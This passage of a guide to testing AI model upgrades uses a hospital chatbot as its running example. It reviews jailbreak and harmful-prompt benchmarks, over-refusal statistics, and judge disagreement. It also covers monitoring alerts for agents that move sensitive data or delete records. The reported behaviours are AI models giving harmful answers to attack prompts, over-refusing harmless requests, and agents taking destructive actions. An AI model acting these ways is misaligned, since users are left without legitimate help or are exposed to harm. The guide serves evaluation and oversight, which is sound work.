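GPT-5.2's result is better than it looks, because Akinode and colleagues screened some of the prompts with that model and dropped those it easily refused. From Grok 4 to Grok 4.3, attack success fell in English but rose slightly in the African languages, so testing only in English would have shown only the improvement. The comparison is weak, though, because xAI withdrew Grok 3 and Grok 4 during the study and the researchers could report only the results they already had.

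### The quality of the advice

A model's answer to a harmless question can still put someone in danger. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 450 questions about online privacy, safety and security, asking each model every question five times. The questions came from Reddit posts. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each question that gave points for including important facts and avoiding common mistakes.

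Most new versions scored within three percentage points of the old ones. Grok 4.20 scored 3 points below Grok 4, and GLM 5.1 scored 2 above GLM 4.6. The exception was Qwen 3.6 Plus, which scored 16 points above Qwen 3. Much of that gain probably came from better presentation. Qwen 3 lost points for faults in tone and delivery in 86% of possible cases, compared with 34% for Qwen 3.6 Plus, while the score for facts rose by only about 5 points.

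Some responses can fail seriously even when the average score changes little. Fourteen per cent of all responses scored below 65%. For example, one model told a user who wanted to keep their whereabouts from an abuser to go shopping in disguise. A test that only counts refusals would record that answer as helpful.

In October 2026, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella published *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* They paid 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their chat histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 7 for safety, and the researchers classed a conversation as high-risk if any answer in it scored 3 or less. The table shows the share of high-risk conversations by model.

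| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

The rate rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, although GPT-4o and GPT-5 were almost the same. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe GPT-5.2 as safer than GPT-5.1 only in India and Nigeria, but in their figures its rate is lower in all four countries. Some of the GPT-5.2 rates are based on as few as 30 conversations, so three conversations could change a rate by 10 percentage points.

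People may have asked the newer models harder questions, so the researchers looked at 240 users who had asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about health. The judge rated 19.0% of these users' GPT-5 conversations as high-risk, compared with 27.8% of their GPT-5.1 conversations. This is better evidence, but the users could still have brought more serious problems to GPT-5.1.

The scoring method may explain part of the rise. A conversation counts as high-risk if it contains even one bad answer, so longer conversations are more likely to be high-risk. If each answer had a 3% chance of a low score, a conversation with five answers would be high-risk 14% of the time and one with ten answers 26% of the time. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models sustain longer conversations. If so, the high-risk rate could rise even if individual answers were no more dangerous, though users would still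 be exposed to more risk overall. The paper concludes only that risk did not decline as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT, and its data support that.

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in early 2026, thousands of users protested that the newer models had lost their empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran 14 scripted conversations with people in distress, five times each, on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. The scripts kept the questions the same, and an automated system scored the replies out of 10.

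GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini had almost identical empathy scores. Crisis detection improved from 8.41 with GPT-4o to 9.20 with GPT-5-mini, but advice safety, which includes leaving professional matters to professionals, fell from 9.70 to 9.28. In a conversation with a child who self-harmed, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for crisis detection in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored about two points lower on advice safety. The combined score barely changed, so anyone who looked only at that would have missed both shifts. GPT-5-mini is a small version of GPT-5, while GPT-4o was a full-sized model, so size may explain some of the difference.

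### Why the findings can all be right

Most of these results conflict only if "safety" means the same thing in each study.

| Study | What the models received | What counted as failure | Change in newer versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | Attacks in text and images | Apparently any harm, however mild | Worse for GPT and Claude, better for Pixtral and Qwen |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Toxic and harmless prompts | Unsafe answers, and refusals of harmless prompts | Families kept their order, but refusals moved |
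| Nakao and Takemoto | Blunt orders to a hospital robot | A breach of medical ethics | Better on average, uneven for Gemini and Qwen |
| Akinode and colleagues | Harmful prompts in eight languages | An answer that fulfilled the harmful aim | Better for GPT, mixed for Grok |
| Meiklejohn and colleagues | Honest questions about online safety | Missing or mistaken advice | Little change, except for Qwen |
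| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Real health conversations | One risky answer in a conversation | Worse up to GPT-5.1, then lower |
| Keeman and Keeman | Scripted conversations about distress | Missed crises, unsafe advice and other faults | Better at spotting crises, worse on advice |

Suppose someone on the hospital's public website asks about a lethal dose and says it is for a play. The old model refuses. The new one withholds the dose but describes how an overdose develops and gives the number of the poisons line. Ford and colleagues' raters might call the new answer mildly harmful and record a successful attack. The judge in *TukaBench* probably wouldn't record one, because the answer doesn't serve the harmful aim. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's judge might score the answer as safe because it refers the person to professional help. The same upgrade could therefore look like a regression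 in one study and an improvement or no change in the others.

The studies of advice are closer to what the hospital's patients will experience, while the studies of attacks are closer to what a malicious visitor might achieve, so neither kind can replace the other. Together, they are good evidence that an upgrade doesn't necessarily improve every kind of safety, though none of them shows that newer models are generally less safe.

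### A perfect score with nothing to grade

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) turns new government rules on AI into test prompts. It tests each model with 2,680 prompts covering 335 kinds of risk in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. A judge model gives each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. A safety score summarises how often a system refused or answered harmlessly. Here it is the average of the judge's ratings, but other benchmarks use different formulas.

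In July 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00, while the other 12 models ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Naphade attributes the perfect scores entirely to moderation in the providers' APIs, which blocked every prompt before it reached the model. These two scores therefore don't measure how either model behaves.

It is also unclear what blocked the prompts. They covered cheating at school, offensive language and political persuasion as well as weapons and hacking, while the safeguards OpenAI and Anthropic describe concentrate on a few areas, mainly biology and cybersecurity. A classifier broad enough to catch all 2,680 prompts in four languages would probably block a lot of ordinary work too, but Naphade didn't test any harmless requests.

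Account-level enforcement could explain part of this result. If OpenAI had cut off access to GPT-5.5 alone, GPT-4o would still have answered, as it did. But OpenAI usually warns users before restricting access, so the early prompts should have got through unless the restriction was already in place. It may have been, because Naphade had used other OpenAI models to write and revise thousands of attack prompts. Those models and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept working, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have suspended Naphade's whole account.

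An ordinary software fault is also possible. Newer models reject some settings that older ones accept, and software that doesn't check the error code can record the resulting error as a block. Naphade reports no error codes, so the published results don't show which explanation is correct. Sending a few harmless questions from the same account during the test would have helped. If the API had rejected those too, the score would have measured the state of the account or a fault in the software.

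Even if content classifiers did stop every prompt, GPT-5.5's score of 1.00 would apply only to customers with the same safeguards. The difference between that score and GPT-4o's 0.57 does not show that OpenAI had trained a much safer model.

### What else moves a score

Naphade also ran the older AIR-BENCH 2024 prompts with the same judge and scoring. In English, Kimi K2, a Chinese model, scored 0.81 on the old prompts and 0.62 on the new ones, dropping from second to seventh among the 12 models that the APIs didn't block. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 0.69 to 0.49, while Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.61 to 0.64. If one release had been tested on the old prompts and the next on the new ones, Kimi would have seemed to become much less safe even if the model hadn't changed.

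The choice of benchmark matters just as much for over-refusal. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but only 1.6% of those in XSTest, another set of safe questions that sound dangerous.

A benchmark may also penalise behaviour that the customer wants. *AIR-BENCH Live* treats advice in heavily regulated industries, which probably include medicine, as a risk. A hospital that has bought a chatbot to answer clinical questions would not want it to score 1.00 in this category. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.42 and GPT-4o scored 0.10.

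Which of two models scores as safer can depend on the language tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly safer than Gemini 2.5 Pro in English, with scores of 0.65 and 0.63, but clearly less safe across all four languages, with scores of 0.53 and 0.60. English makes up a quarter of the overall score, so Flash's average for the other three languages must be about 0.49. DeepSeek V3.2, however, scored a little higher across all languages than in English.

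Al Hasan and Biswas graded every response with two judge models. The judges' results had a correlation of 0.99 on how often each model refused harmless prompts, but only 0.36 on unsafe answers. One judge put Llama 3.1 8B's rate of unsafe answers at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%, so switching judges between two releases could look like a tenfold change in safety. The judges differed most on answers that mixed a warning with some help, a kind of answer that newer training methods encourage.

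Risk ratings also depend on what information the judge is given. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella rescored 5,657 conversations after giving the judge the health details each user had revealed in earlier chats. The share rated high-risk rose from 29.3% to 44.9%, though the answers were the same. For example, advice to lift heavy weights looks harmless if the judge isn't told that the user has had bowel surgery.

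In African languages, GPT-3.5 refused 17.8% of the harmful prompts in *TukaBench* and gave harmful answers to 38.1%. The other 44.1% of its replies didn't address the request, often because it hadn't understood the prompt. A test that labels replies only as safe or harmful would count these as safe. GPT-4o failed to address the request only 15.8% of the time, so some of its safety had to come from refusing prompts it understood. A model that gets better at a language can lose the protection that misunderstanding provided, so attacks may succeed more often even if its safety training is just as good.

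### When providers report a worse score

Providers sometimes report regressions themselves, usually in the model card or system card for a release. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on two automated tests of whether answers broke its safety policies, by 4.1% for text prompts and 9.6% for prompts with images. Google attributed part of the decline to false positives, but also acknowledged that the new model followed instructions more closely, including some problematic ones.

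Both explanations are plausible. False positives are a fault in the test and need no action from customers, but if the model now follows instructions more closely, a hospital might have to rewrite its system prompt. Google didn't publish enough detail for customers to tell how much each contributed. A single measure can also give an incomplete picture of a model's behaviour. In the robot test, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused almost half of the harmless instructions.

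Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reported that the model produced fewer violations than Gemini 2.5 Pro on text and slightly more on images. Google said its staff reviewed the cases where the newer model did worse and found that nearly all were false positives or not serious. This review is more reassuring than an automated score alone, but outsiders can't see the examples.

OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 described a different kind of regression. The version without extended reasoning was worse than its predecessor at prioritizing instructions by source, and OpenAI promised a fix. A test made up only of harmful questions could miss this regression, which matters to any customer whose system prompt limits what users can ask for.

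These disclosures are to the providers' credit, since a company could hide a decline by changing the test or leaving it out. But the most candid company's card may look the worst, so the number of regressions admitted is a poor way to compare companies.

### Questions to ask about a safety score

- Did the test cover the model alone or the model with its filters and safeguards, and how many prompts did something block before the model ran?
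- Which snapshot, system prompt, reasoning level and platform did the testers use, and do they match the customer's?
- Did the test include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones? Without them, a system that refuses everything gets full marks.
- How serious does an answer have to be to count as a failure? GPT-5 looks worse or better than GPT-4o depending on whether mild harm counts.
- How did the testers count refusals, partial answers, misunderstandings and technical errors?
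- Did the same people or the same judge model grade both versions, and did anyone check a sample of the grades?
- Are the prompts in the languages that the customer's users speak, and do they resemble what those users ask?
- How many times did the testers run each prompt, and is the difference between versions larger than chance would produce?

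## Testing a new release before switching to it

Published scores can't tell a hospital how a new release will answer its own nurses and patients, so it has to put the same questions to both versions. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost before moving live traffic. For safety, the hospital also needs to count harmful answers and over-refusals. The full procedure has seven steps:

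1. Record the full present configuration.
2. Pin the old and new models to fixed snapshots.
3. Build a private test set of harmful, borderline and harmless requests from the application's own traffic.
4. Run both versions on every request several times.
5. Compare the results request by request, and trace any large difference to its cause.
6. Try the new release on a small share of live traffic.
7. Decide, using limits that the team wrote down before the first run.

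The team has to do most of this testing while the old model is still available, because nobody can run it after the provider shuts it down.

### Preparing and running the test

The hospital should keep the record on its own systems, covering everything from the model snapshot to the fallback model, along with saved copies of the old version's answers. OpenAI used to let customers store prompts and run tests on its platform, but scheduled both features to shut down on 30 November 2026, 11 days before it retires GPT-5. A hospital that relied on these features and GPT-5 had to move its system prompt, tests and model at about the same time.

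A large organisation may also have applications that everyone has forgotten. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes a usage report that customers can download, broken down by model and by API key (the code that identifies an application). The report would show whether an old script still calls the model that is about to be retired.

For each test request, the team writes down the acceptable outcome before seeing any of the model's answers. For a question about a lethal dose, the acceptable outcome could be a full answer on a hospital ward's tablet but only safety advice on the hospital's public website. Borderline requests like this one should make up a large share of the test set, because two versions are most likely to differ on them.

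The set should stay private, because if the prompts appear online, a later model may be trained on them and score better without being safer. The team should also hold back some prompts for a final check, since it will probably adjust the system prompt to fix failures on the rest.

The team should run both versions in the same hours, because a provider can change its safeguards overnight. It should also run the same prompts through the old version twice to see how many results change without an upgrade, since identical requests can get different answers. If the results for 30 prompts differ between two runs of the old version, and 36 differ between the old version and the new one, most of those 36 differences are noise.

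Sending thousands of harmful prompts in a test can look like abuse to the provider. The team should first ask the provider about its testing rules, and give the tests their own safety identifier so that a block doesn't affect a real user. The team can check whether the provider has restricted the account by spreading a few plainly harmless questions through the run.

### Finding the cause of a difference

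Suppose the new release leaves more harmless questions unanswered. The team can find out why by changing one thing at a time, with the same prompts and the same judge model throughout. It starts with the new model on the old settings, then runs both models with the adjustable filters off. With invented results for 1,000 harmless requests, the comparison might look like this:

| Model | Adjustable filters | Requests without a useful answer |
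|---|---|---|
| Old | On | 30 |
| New | On | 80 |
| Old | Off | 20 |
| New | Off | 25 |

The upgrade adds 50 unanswered requests with the filters on but only five with them off, so the filters account for about 45 of the 50. Rewriting the system prompt to make the model less cautious would be the wrong fix, because it would not change the filters.

The filter itself may have changed, or the new model may write in a way that triggers the same filter more often. To tell these apart, the team can send the saved answers from both models through one filter. This is possible with Amazon's guardrails and OpenAI's moderation endpoint, but not with Google Cloud's filters, which come with the model.

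Provider safeguards stay on in all four runs, so the team should count blocks by these safeguards separately, using the codes and categories in the response data. A Microsoft customer without approval to turn off the main filters can set them to the loosest threshold for this comparison.

A new model sometimes rejects settings that the old one accepted. Anthropic has removed temperature from the latest version of its API, and on earlier API versions, Claude 4.7 and later models reject any value except the default. A hospital that runs Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature 0 therefore can't run its successor, Opus 5.5, at that setting. It needs three runs on an earlier API version: Opus 4.5 at temperature 0, Opus 4.5 at the default, and Opus 5.5 at the default. Comparing the first two runs isolates the effect of temperature, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of the model.

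Other settings have no exact equivalent. Gemini 2.5 models took a "thinking budget", while their replacements take a "thinking level", according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements. The team can test the new model at each level and choose the one that comes closest to the old model's behaviour.

The judge model also needs a fixed snapshot, which its provider will eventually retire. The team should then have the new judge regrade the saved answers from the old version, so that the same judge has graded both versions.

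### A paired comparison on 1,000 prompts

Suppose the team runs 1,000 harmful prompts three times each on both versions and counts a prompt as failed if any run produces a harmful answer. The old version fails on 30 prompts and the new one on 42.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 946 | 24 |
| Old version fails | 12 | 18 |

The 946 prompts that both versions pass, and the 18 that both fail, give no information about which is safer. Only the other 36 do. If the versions were equally safe, each of these 36 prompts would be as likely to fail on the old version as on the new one, like the toss of a fair coin. The question is how often 36 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 12. The exact form of McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, gives the answer:

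p = 2 × [C(36,0) + C(36,1) + … + C(36,12)] / 2^36 ≈ 0.065

C(36,k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 36. The sum covers every split in which one particular version has 12 or fewer failures, and the factor of 2 allows for either version being the worse one. Equally safe versions would therefore produce a gap at least this large about 6.5% of the time.

That is above 5%, the usual cut-off, so the result is inconclusive and is not evidence that the versions are equally safe. The data are consistent with anything from about one fewer failure per 1,000 prompts to about 23 more, an increase that a hospital might reject even if it would accept the lower figure.

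A common approximation to the same test gives p ≈ 0.046, just under the cut-off. A team should choose its method in advance, because if it tries both and reports the one it prefers, it can reach either conclusion. It should also use a paired test, because both versions received the same prompts. Comparing only the totals, 30 and 42, discards the pairing and gives p ≈ 0.15.

A larger sample would help. If the true failure rates match those in this example, about 2,100 prompts would give the team an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05, and about 2,700 would give it a 90% chance. If 2,000 prompts produced exactly the same proportions, p would be about 0.006. But if the true gap is half as large, the team would need more than 8,000 prompts for an 80% chance. It should base its sample size on the smallest difference that would change its decision rather than the difference it saw in the first test.

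The extra prompts have to be new. Running the same 1,000 again only measures behaviour on those prompts more precisely, and 50 rewordings of one question give little more information than a single version. The team should also decide the total number of prompts before testing. If it keeps adding prompts and stops as soon as p falls below 5%, then even when the two versions don't differ, it will find a difference far more than 5% of the time.

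Comparing each category separately can also produce false alarms. With ten categories and no real change, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a difference at the 5% level. The team should treat such a difference as a reason to read the answers and test more prompts in that category.

A model that passes every trial can still have a failure rate above zero. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would get through 300 independent trials without a failure about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). No failures in 300 trials is therefore consistent with a true rate of almost 1%. For the application in the earlier threshold example, which receives 200 harmful requests a day, that could mean about two harmful answers a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no failures.

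### The trial on live traffic

The safest way to begin is to send the new model a copy of each live request and store its answers, while patients see only the old model's answers. For an agent, the team must disconnect the new model from real tools, or it could send every email a second time. The hospital also has to check that its privacy rules allow the duplicate processing.

Next, the team gives the new release to perhaps 5% of users. It should assign users rather than individual messages, so that a conversation doesn't switch between models. If the application receives 100,000 requests a day, about 5,000 will go to the new release, almost all of them harmless. If over-refusal rose from 1% to 2%, the trial would produce about 100 wrongful refusals or blocks a day instead of 50, which the team could notice quickly.

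Harmful answers are much harder to measure this way. The trial would receive about 10 harmful requests a day, and at the new version's failure rate of 4.2% it would produce one harmful answer every two or three days. A week without one is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the test set remains the better measure. The trial is more useful for finding over-refusal, delays and software faults that the test set missed. The old version should stay ready throughout so that the team can switch back within minutes.

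### A decision rule

A limit on harmful answers alone would approve a model that refuses everything, and a limit on over-refusal alone would approve one that refuses nothing. The hospital needs both, with a separate limit for the most severe categories. These figures are only examples:

| Test requests | Change allowed from the old version | Ceiling for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, ordinary categories | 1 percentage point more failures | 6% |
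| Harmless, or borderline but acceptable | 2 percentage points more over-refusals | 5% |
| Severe, such as methods of suicide | None | No failures on 300 different prompts |

In the first two rows, the upper end of the 95% range has to be within the limit, not just the measured figure. The new version in the example failed on 4.2% of harmful prompts, with an upper end of about 5.6%, which is within the limit for the failure rate. But the increase from the old version could be as large as 2.3 percentage points, which is over the limit for an increase, so the team can't approve the new version yet. The team could test more prompts, or add an instruction to the system prompt and run the whole test again.

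The rule puts the burden of proof on the new release. If the team rejected a release only when the difference was statistically significant, almost any model would pass a small test, since small tests rarely find significant differences. The rule also requires a larger test set. Even if the two versions were equally safe and disagreed as often as in the example, the team would need about 2,800 harmful prompts for an 80% chance of showing that the increase was under 1 point. With 1,000 prompts, a limit of about 1.7 points is more realistic.

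The ceiling is there because small regressions add up. Five upgrades that each raise the failure rate by almost 1 point would all pass the first limit, but would leave the hospital with a failure rate almost 5 points higher than it started with.

Severe categories need their own row in the results because a total can hide failures in them. If a new release fails on five more prompts about suicide methods and five fewer about insults, the total doesn't change. A single failure in a severe category should stop the upgrade until the team has read the answer, fixed the cause and tested again. The team should also run the same test on the old version. If that version fails too, keeping it isn't safe either, and the hospital should tighten its output filter while it looks for a better model.

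### Testing the fallback model

A fallback model answers requests that a classifier has blocked on the main model, which are often the most sensitive ones. With sticky routing, it also answers ordinary questions from the same conversations. It should therefore pass the same test set as the main model, under the same decision rule.

Anthropic keeps a separate list of permitted fallbacks for each main model, so the team should name the ones it has tested and, before upgrading, check that they are on the new release's list. The team can also give the fallback its own reasoning settings and output limit, and should record these with the rest of the configuration.

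Sending the test set directly to the fallback model covers most of its behaviour, but not the handover from the first model. The team also needs prompts that trigger a block before the answer starts, partway through it, and late in a long conversation. If the fallback model takes over partway through a streamed answer, the combined text could repeat a dose or omit a warning. After a switch from Opus 5.5, most fallback models can't read its earlier reasoning, so they continue with less information than Opus had.

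The fallback model may be retired before the main model. Anthropic says it won't retire Fable 5 before 9 June 2027, but it could retire Opus 4.8, a common fallback for Fable 5, from 28 May 2027. Anthropic requires a request to be valid for every model named in it, so retiring the fallback would probably make all requests that name it fail, not only the blocked ones.

### Why the old version is temporary

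A hospital that rejects a new release can stay on the old one only until the provider retires it. For example, OpenAI's deprecations page gives 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the GPT-5 snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, the alias `gpt-5`, and the mini, nano and pro versions. OpenAI gave notice on 11 June, six months earlier.

Even with that much notice, customers had trouble planning. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed only the dated snapshots. In the forum thread *Clarification needed*, a GPT-5 mini customer asked whether the undated alias would keep working, and quoted a notice that gave the date as 10 December. The later version of the page settles both the alias's status and the date, but a careful team would still finish a few days early.

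OpenAI also changed its recommended replacement for GPT-5 during the notice period, from GPT-5.6 Sol in August to GPT-6.1 Sol by November. A hospital that had spent the summer testing GPT-5.6 Sol didn't have to start again, because OpenAI hadn't announced a shutdown date for that model, but it would probably face its next forced upgrade sooner than if it had moved to GPT-6.1 Sol.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires less. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are getting only three months, which doesn't fit this policy.

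| Model | Notice given | End date | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | They fail |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | They fail |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | They fail |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | They fail |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash answers them |
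| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon answers them |

When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions of that model. A hospital using a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 loses access to it on 14 January 2027, and from 6 January it can no longer train a replacement through OpenAI's self-service platform.

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, and recent retirements came at or just after that minimum. It emails customers who use its own API but tells those on cloud platforms to look up the retirement dates. Amazon Bedrock and the Claude service that Google manages set their own schedules.

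Google's notice periods on the Gemini API have been the shortest. On 18 September 2026, Google told customers in its release notes that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated and will continue to be served until further notice". It gave notice for two of them, 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, 45 days later and began rerouting their requests 29 days after that. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on 13 August and was sending its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash by 8 October, eight weeks later.

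The redirects that surprised developers in 2025 involved previews, but these involved stable models. Google announced the changes this time, though an application whose developers missed the announcement would still start using another model. Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that this is worse than a shutdown, because a shutdown causes errors on the first day while a rerouted request can still succeed. An outage would be a serious problem for a hospital, but staff would know about it, whereas after a reroute an untested model could answer patients for weeks unnoticed.

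The dates also differ between Google's platforms. Google shut down the general-use 2.5 models on its cloud platform before it began rerouting requests on the Gemini API. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer reported finding an October 2026 retirement date for that model on the cloud platform but none on the Gemini API.

Providers sometimes postpone a shutdown. OpenAI planned to end the test version of its live voice interface on 27 February 2026, then moved the date to 12 May. A hospital can't count on a delay, but OpenAI's list of available models includes a `shutdown_date` field, which the hospital's software could check every day and report to the team.

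Two to four weeks is very little time to collect prompts, label them, run both versions and hold a trial. The hospital should keep its test set ready and test each likely replacement when it comes out, without waiting for a retirement notice. If no replacement has passed by the shutdown date, the hospital could use a model from another provider that has passed, or limit the chatbot to subjects where the new release did well. OpenAI may also sell dedicated capacity that keeps an old model running past that date. If none of these options is available, the hospital should turn the chatbot off until a model passes.

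## What to monitor after deployment

A pre-release test changes only the model, but several things can change at once in live use. In the same week, the provider may adjust a safeguard, a colleague may edit a filter and patients may start asking about a drug in the news. The hospital needs records that show when behaviour changed and are detailed enough to trace the cause.

### What to record on each request

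The application should save one record for each attempt to get an answer. Attempts at the same question should share an ID, since retries and fallback can turn one question into three or four attempts.

| Field | What it helps to find |
|---|---|
| Time, conversation ID, and the provider's request and response IDs | The exact call behind a complaint or a provider's warning |
| Model requested and model that answered | A moved alias, a reroute or a fallback |
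| Snapshot, platform and region | A change that affects only one cloud or data centre |
| System prompt, tools, document collection, reasoning and sampling settings | A change on the hospital's own side |
| Filter configuration, including any override for that request | An edited threshold or the wrong guardrail |
| Filter scores, including scores for text that passed | Text moving closer to a threshold |
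| Whether each filter ran | Traffic that nobody checked |
| Status code, stop reason and category | The layer that blocked, and the subject |
| Fallback attempts, and the delay before the first word | Blocks that users never saw, and extra provider checks |
| Hashed user ID | One person behind many blocks |

The application should save a hash of the system prompt it actually sent, because a version label can be wrong. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran with altered system prompts on the social network X three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a bad update for the third, according to Chauvin and colleagues. A hash would reveal such an edit even if nobody had changed the version number.

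The provider's request and response IDs matter most when an alert arrives. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes alerts about agents that may have misread their instructions before moving sensitive data or deleting something. The alert includes both IDs but no transcript, so a hospital, for example, can't find out what the agent did if it didn't save those IDs.

These fields are often stored in different places, such as the application's log, the cloud platform's log and the provider's dashboard. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists such scattered logs among the main practical barriers to monitoring. Copying the shared ID into every log lets staff match the related records.

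### Privacy and retention

The hospital could keep two sets of records. The first would hold the fields in the table without any conversation text, which is enough for most of the measures below. The second would hold prompts and answers for blocked exchanges, complaints and a review sample. Few people should have access to the second set, and the hospital should delete its contents sooner than those of the first, perhaps after 30 days unless the law requires longer.

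OpenAI recommends hashing a username or email address to make a safety identifier, and sending a session ID for visitors who haven't logged in. An ordinary hash of a staff email gives little protection inside the hospital, because anyone with the staff list can hash every address and look for a match. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret value, prevents this. Session IDs protect visitors better but make repeated misuse harder to spot, since a visitor who starts a new session looks like a new person.

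Even a keyed hash doesn't make the record anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of someone's activity can identify them even when the identifier doesn't. If four nurses work a night shift, a colleague who sees a record of a question about insulin overdoses at 3.12 a.m. may be able to guess who asked it.

Microsoft has a preview feature that stores prompts and answers in Purview, its data-governance service. Purview can then apply data security policies, but only if the application passes on each user's own Microsoft sign-in. Requests authenticated another way, such as with a shared key, appear in the audit records, but the policies don't apply to them.

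A hospital with a zero-retention agreement still needs a copy of the text, even though the provider doesn't keep one. OpenAI's alerts to customers with these agreements leave out the usual reason, although OpenAI's *Safety*, a reference page for programmers, lists a more detailed explanation that is temporarily available in some cases. The hospital's own log may therefore be the only lasting record of what happened.

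### Seven measures and what each one misses

| Measure | How to count it | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block rate by category | Blocked requests as a share of all requests, with filters and provider safeguards separate | A changed filter or safeguard, or a wave of attacks | Harm that gets through |
| Text-refusal rate by category | Share of sampled answers that a judge model labels as refusals | A model or system prompt that has become more cautious | Whether the refusals were justified |
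| Fallback share | Share of answers from a model other than the one requested | Users getting a weaker model | Poor answers from the main model |
| Harmful answers | Human review of a sample | Harm that every layer let through | Rare harm, unless the sample is large |
| Overturned blocks | Share of reviewed blocks that a person judges wrong | Over-refusal by filters and safeguards | Over-refusal by the model |
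| User complaints | Complaints per 10,000 conversations | Faults that nobody thought to measure | People who leave quietly, or who wanted the harmful answer |
| Provider warnings | Every warning, alert and suspension | Patterns of misuse across many requests | Errors that break no provider policy, such as a wrong dose |

The block rate is the easiest metric to collect, but it can stay steady while protection gets much worse. Suppose an application receives 20,000 requests a day and blocks 240 of them, or 1.2%. Forty of the requests are harmful, and the filter catches 36. If a new classifier catches only 18, the number of blocks falls to 222, while the number of missed harmful requests rises from 4 to 22. Chance alone moves the daily count by at least 18 about one day in four, so the drop wouldn't stand out. If the new classifier also blocks 18 more harmless requests, the count will stay at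 240.

Reviewing blocks can expose this second case, but slowly. The share of blocks that are wrong would rise from 85% to about 93%. A team could easily miss that difference after 50 reviews in one day, but would probably see it after 350 over a week.

Harmful answers are harder to find because they are rare. If 4 of the day's 20,000 requests led to a harmful answer, a daily random sample of 200 would include one about every 25 days. Reviewers should read more of the answers that are likely to be harmful, such as those that scored just under a threshold, came soon after a block or drew a complaint. If 400 answers a day fall into this group and reviewers find one harmful answer in every 100 they read, a rough estimate for the whole group is four a day.

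Teams still have to sample the answers that the filters don't flag. If they read 100 of these a day for a month and found nothing harmful, there could still be about 19 harmful ones a day among the remaining 19,360.

Complaints come from an unrepresentative group of users. A participant in a NIST workshop said that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. OpenAI recommends giving users an easy way to report problems and having a person read and respond to the reports. The hospital could put a report button beside each answer and each block message. A nurse who is refused dosing information will use it, but a visitor who asks for overdose instructions and gets them won't.

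A single provider warning deserves attention even if every other measure looks normal. OpenAI lists misuse of API keys among the reasons for an account warning, so someone who stole the hospital's key may have sent the requests that triggered it. OpenAI also lets software look up each notice, which is marked "warning" or "deactivation" and includes the identifier concerned. The hospital can send these notices to the team on duty instead of relying on one person to check their inbox.

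The absence of an alert is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, because OpenAI's misalignment checks don't cover its older Chat Completions interface. On the newer Responses interface, they can stop a conversation automatically only if the application preserves the conversation's context in certain ways. An alert may also arrive after an agent has deleted records. When OpenAI does stop a request, the application may receive error 403 with the code `misalignment_policy_violation`. The application should halt the agent's remaining actions, keep the IDs and ask a person to inspect what has already changed. Retrying won't help, because OpenAI provides no general way to resume a stopped conversation.

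### Test prompts on a schedule

If the number of blocks in a hospital's application doubles overnight, either the system or its users' behaviour has changed. The hospital can tell which by sending the same test prompts through the live application every night, with the same settings and saved documents. Users can't affect the results, so a difference larger than the usual variation points to a change in the system.

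| | Test results unchanged | Test results changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Live measures unchanged** | No sign of a change | The system changed on subjects that users rarely raise, or two changes cancelled out |
| **Live measures changed** | Users probably changed | The system changed |

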